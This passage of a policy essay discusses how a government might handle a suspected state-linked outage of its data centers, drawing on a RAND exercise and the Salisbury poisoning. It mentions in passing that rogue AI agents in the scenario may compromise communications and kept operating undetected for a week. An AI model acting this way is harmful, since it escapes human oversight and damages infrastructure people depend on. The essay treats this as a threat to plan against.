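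The host should demand that the data center's operator and the main AI developers keep all relevant logs, then ask them to search their records for traces of the incident. RAND's players expected to need this help because much of the expertise in AI is in private companies. The request could alert an insider, or reach the rival's government through a company based there, so it should include only the details needed for a search. If a rogue AI agent may have compromised ordinary communications, as players in one of the exercises feared, the host should send the request by a separate, secure channel.

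The affected state should ask the rival about the outage privately, through whatever contact channel still works. An innocent rival can then disconnect a suspicious machine without admitting anything. A guilty one may use the warning to delete evidence, so the affected state should copy its own records first and avoid revealing how it traced the machine. The rival may also mistake a question for an ultimatum, especially if a minister is publicly threatening it at the same time.

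### The following weeks

The host should not publicly accuse anyone until the investigators have a finding, or at least until it has decided what it would do next. It still has to tell people something, because if officials are silent, an anonymous source or a false claim of responsibility will fill the gap, as happened after the Vermont laptop alert and the Dyn attack. Silence may also worry the rival, which sees the host's forces on alert without an explanation.

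It is safer for a state to issue regular statements about what has failed, what engineers have ruled out and when the next update will come. These shouldn't describe the evidence in detail while an intruder may still be active, or encourage citizens to act on their own. Some players in RAND's game thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck systems the country needed for its recovery. After an outage, angry citizens could attack the rival's websites, and the rival might blame the citizens' own government.

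### The case against waiting

Waiting can leave an attacker free to continue, as the AI agents in RAND's scenario did during the week before the players learned about them. This is a strong reason to isolate machines early, even if that is disruptive, but a weaker reason to strike the rival, because a strike would not have stopped those agents.

A state that waits for proof before assigning blame may also protect the state that caused the outage. Interim measures apply equally to guilty and innocent states, so the guilty one goes unpunished while they last. It can answer private questions slowly, propose a joint inquiry and wait for the public to lose interest. If the finding comes a year later, allies may no longer want to join in sanctions. Other states may also notice that they can gain time by hiding their involvement.

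A long delay also limits a state's legal options. A military response months after an attack ends is hard to justify as self-defense and will probably look like an illegal reprisal. The host could still use countermeasures to obtain compensation, but only if it can show who was responsible.

Britain's response to the Salisbury poisoning shows that a government can act quickly without claiming certainty. In March 2018, somebody used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Eight days later, Prime Minister Theresa May said it was "highly likely" that Russia was responsible. She said that either the Russian state had carried out the attack or it had lost control of the nerve agent, and gave Moscow until the end of the next day to say which. When it offered no credible answer, Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats, and more than 20 other countries later expelled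 Russian officials. British police did not name suspects until September.

The British government could move so fast because its scientists had identified a rare poison developed in Russia, and because expelling diplomats required no proof of responsibility. A host with three data centers offline may have no comparable clue. It can still set a deadline for deciding on a response, so that a guilty rival can't stall forever. Investigators should help choose the deadline, because if it expired before they could learn anything, the cabinet would be guessing again.
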